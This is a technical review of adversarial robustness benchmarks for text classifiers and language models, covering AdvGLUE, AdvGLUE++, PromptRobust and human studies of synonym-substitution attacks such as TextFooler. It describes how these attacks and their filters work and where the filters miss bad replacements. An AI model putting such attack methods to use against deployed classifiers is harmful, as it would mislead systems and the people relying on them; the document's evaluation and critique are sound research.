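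The 84.3% is the LSTM's accuracy under one attack, particle swarm search, on 1,000 random reviews. Under PWWS the same network was 76.8% accurate, so a guarantee that covered both attacks couldn't be higher than that. The claimed lead of 16.7 points over interval bound propagation also comes from the particle swarm results.

Most of the BERT baselines in Bouri and Saoud's paper appear to come from TextDefender, but the paper lists SAFER at 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, while TextDefender reports 39.5%. The lower figure would make SAFER worse than no defense, and Bouri and Saoud don't say where it comes from. Their 84.4% for Text-CRS probably comes from the Text-CRS paper, since they matched its attack settings and sample size.

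Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on how fast the rates of change themselves can change. If *T*ᵢⱼₖ is the limit for output *i* and inputs *j* and *k*, their bound on the change in output *i* is

Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ *T*ᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

Their claim that this gives tighter certificates is wrong, because the first sum is already a valid bound on its own and the second is never negative. Training with the extra limits might still make a network more robust, but tests would have to confirm that.

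On Yahoo Answers, where the model sorts questions into ten topics, Bouri and colleagues report a "certified" accuracy of 90.7% for a convolutional network, 23.4 points higher than with the Growth Bound Matrix. This, too, is accuracy under particle swarm search, and they measured it only on 1,000 texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so its accuracy under attack on all texts would be about 0.633 × 0.907, or 57.4%.

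They evidently copied their figures for the earlier defenses from the 2025 paper, since the numbers match to the last decimal. That paper drew its 1,000 texts at random, without excluding those the model had misclassified. The table compares the two methods on the same basis for particle swarm search.

| Dataset and network | Growth Bound Matrix | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
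| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo Answers, convolutional | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo Answers, LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

After this correction, S-GBT performs worse than the older method in all four rows, and also under the other two attacks in the paper, PWWS and the genetic algorithm. The three differences for the LSTM on IMDB are within the margin of error. The other nine range from 8.6 to 12.5 points.

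## AdvGLUE, a fixed set of human-checked examples

The attacks in TextAttack and TextDefender search for new adversarial texts against every model they test. Making the texts once, having people check them, and giving the same set to every model takes less computation. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents such a set, AdvGLUE, built from five of the tasks in GLUE. It uses GLUE's training data, so a model fine-tuned for GLUE can be tested on both.

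| Task | What the model decides | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | 1,420 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 1,864 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 968 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 422 |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 304 |

### From 14 attacks to 4,978 examples

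Wang and colleagues started from GLUE's public development sets and took a sample of 1,000 examples where a set was large. They count 14 attack methods:

- Five change words: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, SememePSO (particle swarm search with HowNet words) and CompAttack, their own attack, which combines several kinds of word change and needs access to the model's gradients.
- Three rewrite the sentence: SCPN paraphrases it to fit a given structure, T3 alters a vector that represents its syntax tree, and AdvFever applies fixed rewriting rules.
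- Two add distractions. StressTest appends phrases such as "and true is true", and CheckList adds random links and user names.
- Four come from people. CheckList and StressTest appear again here, with templates that test negation, the order of events and numbers. ANLI consists of sentences that annotators wrote to fool a model, and AdvSQuAD adds sentences that look like the answer to a question but aren't.

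The word-changing attacks need a model to search against. Wang and colleagues used three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the successful examples in four steps:

1. An example made against one surrogate must also fool the other two.
2. A word-level attack may change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, only the examples most similar to the original stay in.
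3. Five crowd workers label each example, and at least four must agree.
4. Their label must match the original one.

The workers first had to label 20 ordinary examples of the task and get 85% right. Of the 100 who tried each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

Wang and colleagues sampled the distractions and the human-made examples without applying these steps, because they consider those examples valid already. By their counts, these make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test examples, or about a third. Another 2,546 come from word-level attacks, including 933 with typos from TextBugger.

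Some strange sentences also passed the checks. One QQP question in AdvGLUE reads "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?", where the original had "influenced". It is still labeled a duplicate of a question about who has had the greatest influence on your life.

Wang and colleagues published a tenth of the data as a development set and kept the test set hidden, so researchers had to upload their models to a server for a score. The AdvGLUE website announced the release of the test set, with detailed annotations, on 25 January 2024, so researchers no longer have to do this.

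### How much of the raw output was invalid?

The attack success rate is again *S* / *C*, the share of correctly classified texts on which the attack succeeds. If *K* of the *S* successful examples survive all the filters, then

curated attack success rate = *K* / *C* and filter rate = 1 − *K* / *S*.

On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate falls from 95.38% to 8.97% after curation, which filters out about 91% of its successful examples. No attack has a success rate above 11% on any task after curation. *Adversarial GLUE* concludes in its abstract that around 90% of the generated examples either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators.

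The filter rates don't support that conclusion, because most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator. Suppose the surrogates classify 1,000 SST-2 sentences correctly and TextFooler successfully attacks 954 of them. Filtering removes 606 of the resulting examples because they don't fool all three surrogates, and another 106 because they change too many words. The annotators see the remaining 242. They can't agree on 101 and give 52 a new label, which leaves about 90.

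The appendix gives the share of examples that each step removed. The table averages these shares over the five word-level attacks, and its last column shows the share that annotators rejected out of the examples they saw.

| Task | Doesn't transfer | Too many words changed | Annotators disagree | Label changes | Kept | Rejected by annotators, of those seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 53% |
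| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 68% |

The two automatic steps removed 77% to 85% of the generated examples, slightly more than the 60% to 80% that Wang and colleagues give in their text. The annotators removed only 10% to 14%. The automatic steps may discard valid examples, such as a text with 20% of its words changed, or one that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, which would count as a success in a live test against BERT.

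The annotators rejected between half and nearly three quarters of the examples they saw, which is still a poor result for the attacks. But that rate may not hold for the examples they didn't see. If an attack reverses a sentence's meaning, every competent model should change its answer, so such examples probably pass the transfer step more often than valid ones. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect, letting valid examples through more often. For TextFooler on SST-2, the valid share of its successes, by the annotators' standard, is certain only to lie between 9% and 84%.

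Some rejections are not caused by the attacks. On unmodified GLUE examples, a majority vote of the qualified workers was wrong 5% of the time for SST-2 and 15% for MNLI. The last filtering step would have rejected those examples too.

Filtering also inflates the reported quality figures. Agreement among annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.26 to 0.52 on SST-2 and from 0.11 to 0.44 on QNLI. Some rise was inevitable because the filter removed every example on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed. The filter also raises "human accuracy", which ranges from 85% to 92% across the tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated it by comparing one random annotator with the majority, so after filtering its expected value is at least 80%, however bad the examples are.

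Depending on the task, annotators rejected 22% to 54% of the TextBugger examples they saw, 57% to 78% of TextFooler's and 52% to 83% of BERT-Attack's. TextBugger's misspelled words are usually still recognisable, but the words that TextFooler and BERT-Attack substitute may mean something else. This is also why the finished set contains so many typos.

### FreeLB, SMART and InfoBERT

Wang and colleagues tested FreeLB, InfoBERT and SMART on RoBERTa. The first two also appear in TextDefender. SMART adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a small shift of the word vectors changes the model's output. The table gives accuracy on the AdvGLUE test set. MNLI is split into a "matched" half, from the same genres as the training data, and a "mismatched" half, from other genres.

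| Model | SST-2 | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE | QNLI | QQP | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 58.5% | 50.8% | 39.6% | 45.4% | 52.5% | 57.1% | 50.21 |
| FreeLB | 61.7% | 31.6% | 27.6% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 42.2% | 50.47 |
| SMART | 50.9% | 45.6% | 36.1% | 70.4% | 52.2% | 64.2% | 53.71 |
| InfoBERT | 47.6% | 50.4% | 41.3% | 39.5% | 54.9% | 49.3% | 46.04 |

(The average gives each task equal weight and also takes in a second measure for QQP, the F1 score.)

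FreeLB raises RoBERTa's average AdvGLUE score by a negligible 0.26 points, although Wang and colleagues write that SMART and FreeLB are "particularly helpful" for its robustness. FreeLB gains 3 points on SST-2, 17 on RTE and 10 on QNLI, but loses 19 on matched MNLI, 12 on mismatched MNLI and 15 on QQP. Its accuracy on AdvGLUE's MNLI examples is no better than guessing among three answers, although it gets 90.6% on ordinary MNLI examples. The drop is far too large to be sampling error, and Wang and colleagues don't explain it.

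SMART's average is 3.5 points higher than plain RoBERTa's (the paper reports "over 3.71%"), and all of that lead comes from RTE. SMART gains 25 points on RTE, which adds 5 points to the five-task average, but it averages 1.9 points worse than RoBERTa on the other four tasks. RTE has only 304 of the 4,978 test examples but counts for a fifth of the average. If every example counted equally, RoBERTa would get about 51% right, SMART 50% and FreeLB 48%, assuming the two halves of MNLI are about the same size. SMART also lowered BERT's average from 33.68 to 30.29.

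The results for each type of word change are closer to the question of whether these defenses stop word substitution.

| Model | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | SememePSO | CompAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 56.5% | 57.2% | 60.5% | 49.8% | 55.9% |
| FreeLB | 52.0% | 53.2% | 52.9% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| SMART | 62.9% | 58.0% | 65.1% | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| InfoBERT | 55.5% | 55.8% | 59.0% | 51.3% | 55.5% |

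FreeLB is below plain RoBERTa on four of the five. The four deficits could each be sampling error, but there is no sign of a gain. The human-made material keeps FreeLB's average up. Accuracy rises from 37.8% to 66.9% on CheckList's templates, from 16.6% to 29.0% on ANLI, and from 35.1% to 64.9% on AdvSQuAD, which has only 57 examples. So FreeLB may have helped RoBERTa with negation and the order of events, but that is different from resisting synonyms.

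SMART does better than RoBERTa in all five columns, by 6 points on average. But these columns also weight each task equally, so much of the lead could again come from RTE.

The comparison probably favored the defenses. Wang and colleagues tried several settings for each defense and reported the best, and for InfoBERT they chose partly by its score on the AdvGLUE test set. They list only one setting per task for plain RoBERTa. They also give a single result for each model, though results on a small dataset like RTE can vary a lot between training runs. The phrase "particularly helpful" is therefore defensible for SMART on one task but doesn't describe FreeLB. A few lines later, they more accurately call the improvement from existing robust training methods "incremental".

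These figures are quite different from TextDefender's, where FreeLB improved BERT by 9 to 17 points on AG News. The different model and tasks may fully explain this. But a defense can also do well in a live test by hiding the small changes in confidence that guide the attacker, which doesn't help against texts that have already been written. FreeLB's results on the two tests are consistent with this possibility but don't prove it. Running live attacks on the same RoBERTa models that were tested on AdvGLUE would be a better check.

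### What a fixed set can and cannot show

A fixed set tests every model on the same texts, so nobody can make a defense look better by choosing a weaker attacker. Testing requires only one query per text and no confidence scores, which makes it practical for commercial models. Human checking is also affordable because it only has to happen once.

However, none of the attacks in AdvGLUE target the model under test. A live attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy over a sample of ordinary texts. The AdvGLUE score gives no such bound, because the set contains only texts for which some attack produced a successful example that passed the filters. TextFooler produced an acceptable example for only about 9% of the SST-2 sentences that a surrogate got right, so the rest have no TextFooler version in the set. A score of 50% on AdvGLUE therefore isn't comparable to 50% accuracy under attack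 in TextDefender.

Selection also makes a model's score depend in large part on how much the model resembles the surrogates. The first filter kept only word-level examples that all three surrogates get wrong, so their accuracy on that part of the set is zero. Yet the undefended RoBERTa in the tables above, which Wang and colleagues trained separately with a different random seed, gets 50% to 60% of the same examples right. Si and colleagues found the same effect with BERT on IMDB.

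This should put RoBERTa and anything built on it at a disadvantage. T5, which has a different design, scores 1 point lower than RoBERTa on ordinary GLUE examples but 6.6 points higher on AdvGLUE (56.82). ALBERT and DeBERTa reach 59.22 and 60.86 on AdvGLUE. These three models may be more robust, or they may only make different mistakes from the surrogate models used in the attacks. A defense should also benefit from being different from the surrogates, so the fact that FreeLB and InfoBERT gained nothing over plain RoBERTa on the word-level examples is stronger evidence against them.

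Wang and colleagues respond to this concern by noting that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, averages 41.69, lower than RoBERTa. Their set clearly does contain texts that other models get wrong. But ELECTRA's low average comes entirely from MNLI and RTE. It is level with RoBERTa on SST-2 and ahead on QNLI and QQP. Its 23.0% on RTE is strange, because it gets 90% right on ordinary examples and random guessing would get about 50%. If someone mixed up the two labels during the test, the real figure would be 77%, close to DeBERTa's. I can't tell from the paper whether that happened, but I would not base the defense of the whole design on this model.

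Fixed sets also become less reliable over time, because once the examples are public, they and their answers can end up in the training data of later models. Some researchers train on such examples openly. *Generalizing Trust* (2025), for instance, fine-tuned small language models on part of AdvGLUE++, the successor to AdvGLUE, and tested them on the rest. Since January 2024, anyone collecting text from the web could also have picked up the AdvGLUE test set.

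### AdvGLUE++ and PromptRobust

The last entry on the AdvGLUE leaderboard is from July 2022, when a model from CASIA, a Chinese research institute, took first place with a score of 65.45. By then, researchers were turning to large language models that follow written instructions without any fine-tuning.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested two of these, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the AdvGLUE test set. It also introduced AdvGLUE++, made by running the five word-level attacks against the open models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. These models generate their answers as text, so the attacks used the probability of each possible answer instead of a classifier's output scores. The table gives average accuracies with the simplest instruction.

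| Model | Unmodified texts | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ (Alpaca) | AdvGLUE++ (Vicuna) | AdvGLUE++ (StableVicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.6% | 78.2% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 67.4% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 59.7% |

By the same calculation, the best fine-tuned model on the leaderboard scored 65.8% on AdvGLUE, so GPT-4 was well ahead without any training for these tasks. Warning GPT-4 about typos and synonym substitutions barely changed its score (78.4%). It still made simple mistakes, such as changing its classification of a review when "experienced" was replaced with "skilled".

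*DecodingTrust* takes the much lower scores on AdvGLUE++ as evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are still vulnerable to strong attacks. But the low scores may be due more to wrong labels than to weak models. The description of how AdvGLUE++ was built mentions no human check, and annotators rejected more than half of the examples they saw for AdvGLUE. On the Alpaca version of QQP, GPT-4 gets 23.1% right and GPT-3.5 24.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 got 92.2% on the filtered QQP examples in AdvGLUE. Replacing one word is often enough to give two questions different meanings, and when two models of such different ability fail about equally often, the most likely reason is that many of the labels are wrong.

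Some parts of AdvGLUE++ are also very small. The success rates against mismatched MNLI in the Vicuna version include 38.46%, 76.47% and 81.82%, which are consistent with groups of 13, 17 and 11 examples. *DecodingTrust* computes these success rates as 100% minus accuracy, so they include texts that the model would have got wrong without any attack.

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark first released as PromptBench, alters the instruction given to a model and leaves the text it works on unchanged. If a user asks a model to decide whether a review is positive or negative, the attack misspells or rewords that request. The benchmark has 4,788 altered instructions for 8 tasks, including translation and mathematics, on 13 datasets, and the models tested were not robust to them. The results are useful to people who write instructions for language models, but they don't show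 whether a spammer could disguise a message, because the spammer doesn't write the instruction. According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), the main benchmarks with adversarial typos are PromptRobust, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ and eBench, and all four take their typos from TextBugger.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, mostly as one part of a larger test of trustworthiness. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures how much less accurate compressed language models are on AdvGLUE++ than on ordinary GLUE texts. *aiXamine* (April 2025), a testing platform, used 576 AdvGLUE examples, which matches the size of the public development set without the mismatched half of MNLI.

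A later paper on the same platform, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), published the newest scores in August 2026, covering 121 language models. Its adversarial robustness score is the average of a model's results on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++.

| Model | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 |
| Grok 4 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 67.6 |
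| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 56.9 |

Scores have improved surprisingly little since 2023. Averaging GPT-4's 2023 results in the same way gives about 69, higher than GPT-4o and not far below GPT-5. The instructions and the selection of examples were different, so a gap of a few points isn't meaningful. Still, these models have improved greatly at most other language tasks since then, and it would be odd if they hadn't also improved at judging short film reviews. Wrong labels in AdvGLUE++ would produce this kind of ceiling, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the official answer is wrong. The low scores also suggest that leaked test data hasn't helped these models much so far.

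Deniz and colleagues instead conclude that size alone isn't enough for robustness, because larger models lose much of their advantage on AdvGLUE++. But they wrongly describe AdvGLUE as "clean conditions" and don't consider that the two sets went through different checks.

Deniz and colleagues also report what they call a robustness collapse. Llama 3.1 scores 56.9, but a version of it trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers scores 2.6. They think this kind of training makes a model so sure of its answers that tiny changes to the input can flip them. That can't be the main reason for such a low score, because every question in these sets has two or three possible answers, and a model that guessed would get at least a third of them right. To score 2.6, the model must almost never give an answer that the scoring program accepts, perhaps because it writes out long reasoning instead of the single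 word that the test expects. Its score of 10.0 on the platform's test of sentiment classification with unusual styles and typos also suggests this. *DecodingTrust* had reported separately how often a model gave an answer outside the permitted options, and for GPT-3.5 this reached 9.8% on AdvGLUE with one of the instructions. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an attack fooled a model or the model only ignored the answer format.

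## Whether substituted words keep the meaning

AdvGLUE's annotators rejected more than half of the altered texts they saw. In a live attack nobody checks the texts, so every changed prediction counts as the classifier's error, even if the new words have changed the correct label. The effect on defense scores depends on how often the correct label changes. Several groups have tested this with human readers and got very different results, partly because they asked the readers different questions.

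### Four kinds of constraint

In their reevaluation of TextFooler and the genetic attack, Morris and colleagues describe four kinds of rule that an altered text may have to follow. They illustrate each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
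| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't notice that anyone has altered the text | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The last version keeps the meaning and is acceptable informal English, but "gonna" was first recorded in 1806, so a reader may suspect tampering. Synonym attacks are supposed to satisfy all four constraints, but some other attacks are not. Misspellings break the rules of grammar, and a paraphrase may share few characters with the original.

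The semantics constraint is mainly meant to protect the label, because text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its correct label too. One exception is the task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the label. Much more often, the meaning changes but the label doesn't. For example, a review can lose a good deal of its meaning and still be clearly negative. A study that asks readers about meaning will therefore find more invalid examples than one that asks them for the label.

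### Ratings of TextFooler and the genetic attack

To test whether attacks preserve meaning, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one beside its original to ten crowd workers. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues counted an example as valid if its average rating was at least 4 (agree).

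TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. The wording of the question also matters. Earlier studies asked how "similar" two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning is different.

Surprisingly, the genetic attack did worse despite its stricter limit on word similarity. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler benefits from its sentence-similarity check. The number of changed words may also have mattered, since the genetic attack's original paper reported a much higher share on IMDB than the BERT-Attack team found for TextFooler.

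LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, checked the grammar in place of human judges. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. People rarely make some of these errors. Across 3,115 examples, the number of plural nouns after "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294, as in "a grates, lanky flick".

In the test for suspicion, workers saw original film-review sentences mixed with TextFooler's versions and judged which ones a computer had altered. They judged 69.2% of all the sentences correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They spotted 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals.

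### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then looked for settings that would produce better examples. Their attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search but has three stricter constraints:

- The cosine similarity between a word and its replacement must be at least 0.9, where TextFooler's recipe accepts 0.5.
- The similarity between the two passages must be at least 0.98.
- LanguageTool must find no new errors.

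They chose both thresholds from human ratings. For the first, workers judged whether one word could generally replace another without changing a sentence's meaning. For the second, workers rated 100 examples at each of five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and 0.98 was high enough for them to agree on average that the meaning was preserved.

TextDefender's threshold of 0.84 applies to similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder. According to the appendix on TFAdjusted, TFAdjusted's threshold of 0.98 applies to scores from a BERT model fine-tuned to measure sentence similarity. The two networks spread their scores differently, so the gap between the thresholds doesn't show how much stricter TFAdjusted is.

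The table gives the average ratings and the success rates against BERT. The last three rows show the results after Morris and colleagues removed one of the constraints.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
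| TFAdjusted without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TFAdjusted without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The ratings rose to about 4, and workers found the altered sentences harder to spot, with an accuracy of 58.8%. In one film review, TextFooler had changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits". But the attack now failed on most texts. Under the stricter constraints, it produced no successful example for eight of ten randomly chosen sentences.

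The minimum similarity between words accounts for most of the drop in TFAdjusted's success rate. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even though the minimum sentence similarity of 0.98 still applied. A strict sentence check therefore does little to prevent bad replacements in a long review. TextDefender relies on such a check and sets no minimum similarity between words.

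### How many replacements are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the replacement words. They began with PWWS, which takes its words from WordNet. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS ignores the grouping. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", and "commend" is a synonym, but PWWS may also use "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend".

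PWWS replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 successful attacks on AG News. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. These shares are rough because Chiang and Lee used a program to identify each word's sense in its sentence, and its errors can cause good replacements to be counted as bad ones.

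Chiang and Lee also collected candidates for the words that TextFooler had changed on AG News, taking 30 from each of the other common sources, counter-fitted neighbours and BERT's predictions. They then compared these candidates with WordNet. The table gives the average number of each type.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
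|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

On average, the best source offers about one synonym of any sense per 30 candidates, so TextDefender's limit of 50 candidates is far above the number of real synonyms. However, a word in the "none of these" group may still be usable, because WordNet is a strict standard. Chiang and Lee consider most of this group unrelated to the original words, and their examples support that, but they didn't ask people to judge it, and many of these replacements could still leave a news item's topic unchanged.

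### Why the filters miss bad replacements

An attack can start with poor candidate words and still produce good texts if its constraints filter out the bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested three common constraints on AG News and found weaknesses in each.

Word similarity separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly in the counter-fitted space, but barely separates the right sense of a word from a wrong one. Different forms of the same word, such as "film" and "films", tend to score higher than true synonyms. Raising the similarity threshold therefore removes synonyms before it removes changes of number or tense.

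The Universal Sentence Encoder is not sensitive enough to single words. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a text with random common words, and the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. A threshold of 0.84 would probably let through many texts with several random words.

LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms. In 1,039 news items without detected errors, Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to an incorrect form, but LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors per item. It also finds no grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's examples, although many of the replacements are wrong forms that it doesn't recognise. Such changes look odd but seldom affect the label. The annotators in Chen and colleagues' study accepted nearly every text with changed inflections. Chiang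 and Lee list TFAdjusted's 0.98 as a Universal Sentence Encoder score, which conflicts with the appendix on the attack.

The similarity model can also make the classifier look wrong when it is right. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives an example from SNLI. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the attack changes the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction. But the similarity model gives the original and altered hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary attack would count this as a success.

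To measure how easily the encoder can be fooled, Morris replaced at least three words per text with antonyms and checked whether the similarity stayed above the threshold. Ordinary synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often, and he concludes that most adversarial examples probably expose real errors in the classifier. The comparison doesn't establish this, because neither attack's success rate measures what share of an ordinary attack's examples are invalid, which only human readers can determine.

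### Do readers still give the original label?

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 participants, far more than most earlier studies. They ran nine word-level attacks from TextAttack against classifiers for film and service reviews, using only texts of up to 50 words. Each participant read five altered texts and five unrelated originals, without knowing which was which, and labeled each one positive or negative.

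Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. They thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals, close to the 57% and 19% in the earlier test of suspicion. When told how many words had changed, they identified 52.38% of the changed words. Their suspicions were related to unclear meaning but had little to do with grammar. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

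The 28% of altered texts with a "wrong" label don't all have a new meaning, since participants also got 11% of the originals wrong. Let *a* be their accuracy on originals, *p* the share of altered texts that they gave the original label, and *v* the share whose right label really is unchanged. If participants are equally accurate on both kinds of text, then with two possible labels

*p* = *va* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*), so *v* = (*p* − 1 + *a*) / (2*a* − 1).

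With *a* = 0.8878 and *p* = 0.7186, *v* is 78%, so about 22% of the altered texts would have a different correct answer. The true share may be lower, because participants found altered texts less clear and probably made more mistakes on them.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares four automated attacks with word substitutions made by people. Forty-three crowd workers each received four IMDB reviews and tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier by changing single words while preserving the meaning and grammar. They saw which words mattered most to the classifier and how its prediction changed after each attempt. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

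The table shows how often readers gave the original label to the successful examples in each study.

| Source of the changes | Dyrmishi and colleagues, short reviews | Mozes and colleagues, full IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 86% |
| Particle swarm with HowNet words | 63.5% | 82% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | – |
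| PWWS | 74.8% | – |
| Crowd workers | – | 58% |

The attacks differ greatly in how often they reverse the sentiment of a review. TextFooler seldom does, since its result in the first column is not significantly below the 88.78% for unaltered texts. BAE often does in short texts. With about 100 to 230 judgements per attack, that column's margins of error are roughly five to seven points.

All four attacks probably do better in the second column because the reviews are longer. In one IMDB review, TextFooler reversed the meaning of a sentence by replacing "dullest" with "neatest", which made the film "one of the neatest movies i ve ever seen". The rest of the review still made the writer's opinion clear, so readers gave it the lowest possible sentiment score and its label remained correct.

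The same distinction helps reconcile these figures with the poor ratings of meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants usually gave TextFooler's texts the right label, but when they also saw the originals, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.47 out of 4. AdvGLUE's annotators also judged labels and still rejected most of TextFooler's examples, but they saw a filtered selection and followed a stricter rule for agreement.

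The crowd workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler. The workers had succeeded on 86% when they didn't have to preserve the meaning or the grammar. They needed 10.9 queries per successful, sentiment-preserving example, while TextFooler needed 515. The workers' figure leaves out the queries used to show them the important words. Their low score for preserving sentiment suggests that many gave up the meaning to fool the classifier, despite their instructions. Mozes and colleagues also suggest that changing one word at a time may be too restrictive a task, even for people.

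### What invalid examples do to defense scores

If an attack changes the right answer and the classifier follows, the benchmark marks a correct prediction as wrong. Accuracy under attack then understates robustness. Suppose a share *v* of the successful examples keep their original label. Counting only those as errors gives

corrected accuracy = *A* + (1 − *v*)(clean accuracy − *A*),

where *A* is the reported accuracy under attack.

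In TextDefender's IMDB test under TextFooler, an undefended BERT had 92.1% clean accuracy and 10.3% accuracy under attack. Mozes and colleagues' 93% is the best available value for *v*, since it comes from the same attack on the same kind of text. With that value, BERT's corrected accuracy under attack is 10.3 + (1 − 0.93) × (92.1 − 10.3), or 16.0%. FreeLB++ had 93.2% clean accuracy and 45.3% under attack, and its corrected figure is 48.7%. The correction slightly reduces FreeLB++'s lead over the undefended BERT, from 35.0 points to 32.6.

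This calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The 93% also holds for TextDefender, which attacked BERT and allowed fewer changes. Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa with TextFooler's default settings.
- Every disagreement between the readers and the original label is a real change of label. If some are readers' mistakes, the correction is too large.
- An attack that stopped at an invalid example would not have found a valid one by continuing. This is doubtful, and it also makes the correction too large.
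- The share of valid examples is the same for both models.

The last assumption matters most for comparing defenses. A perfect classifier would change its answer only when the right answer changed, so every successful attack on it would be invalid. A better defense may therefore have a larger share of invalid examples among the successful attacks on it. If only 60% of the successful attacks on FreeLB++ were valid, its corrected accuracy would be 64.5%, and its lead would grow to about 48 points. Nobody can calculate the real figure from the published scores, because these studies had people read attacks on undefended models.

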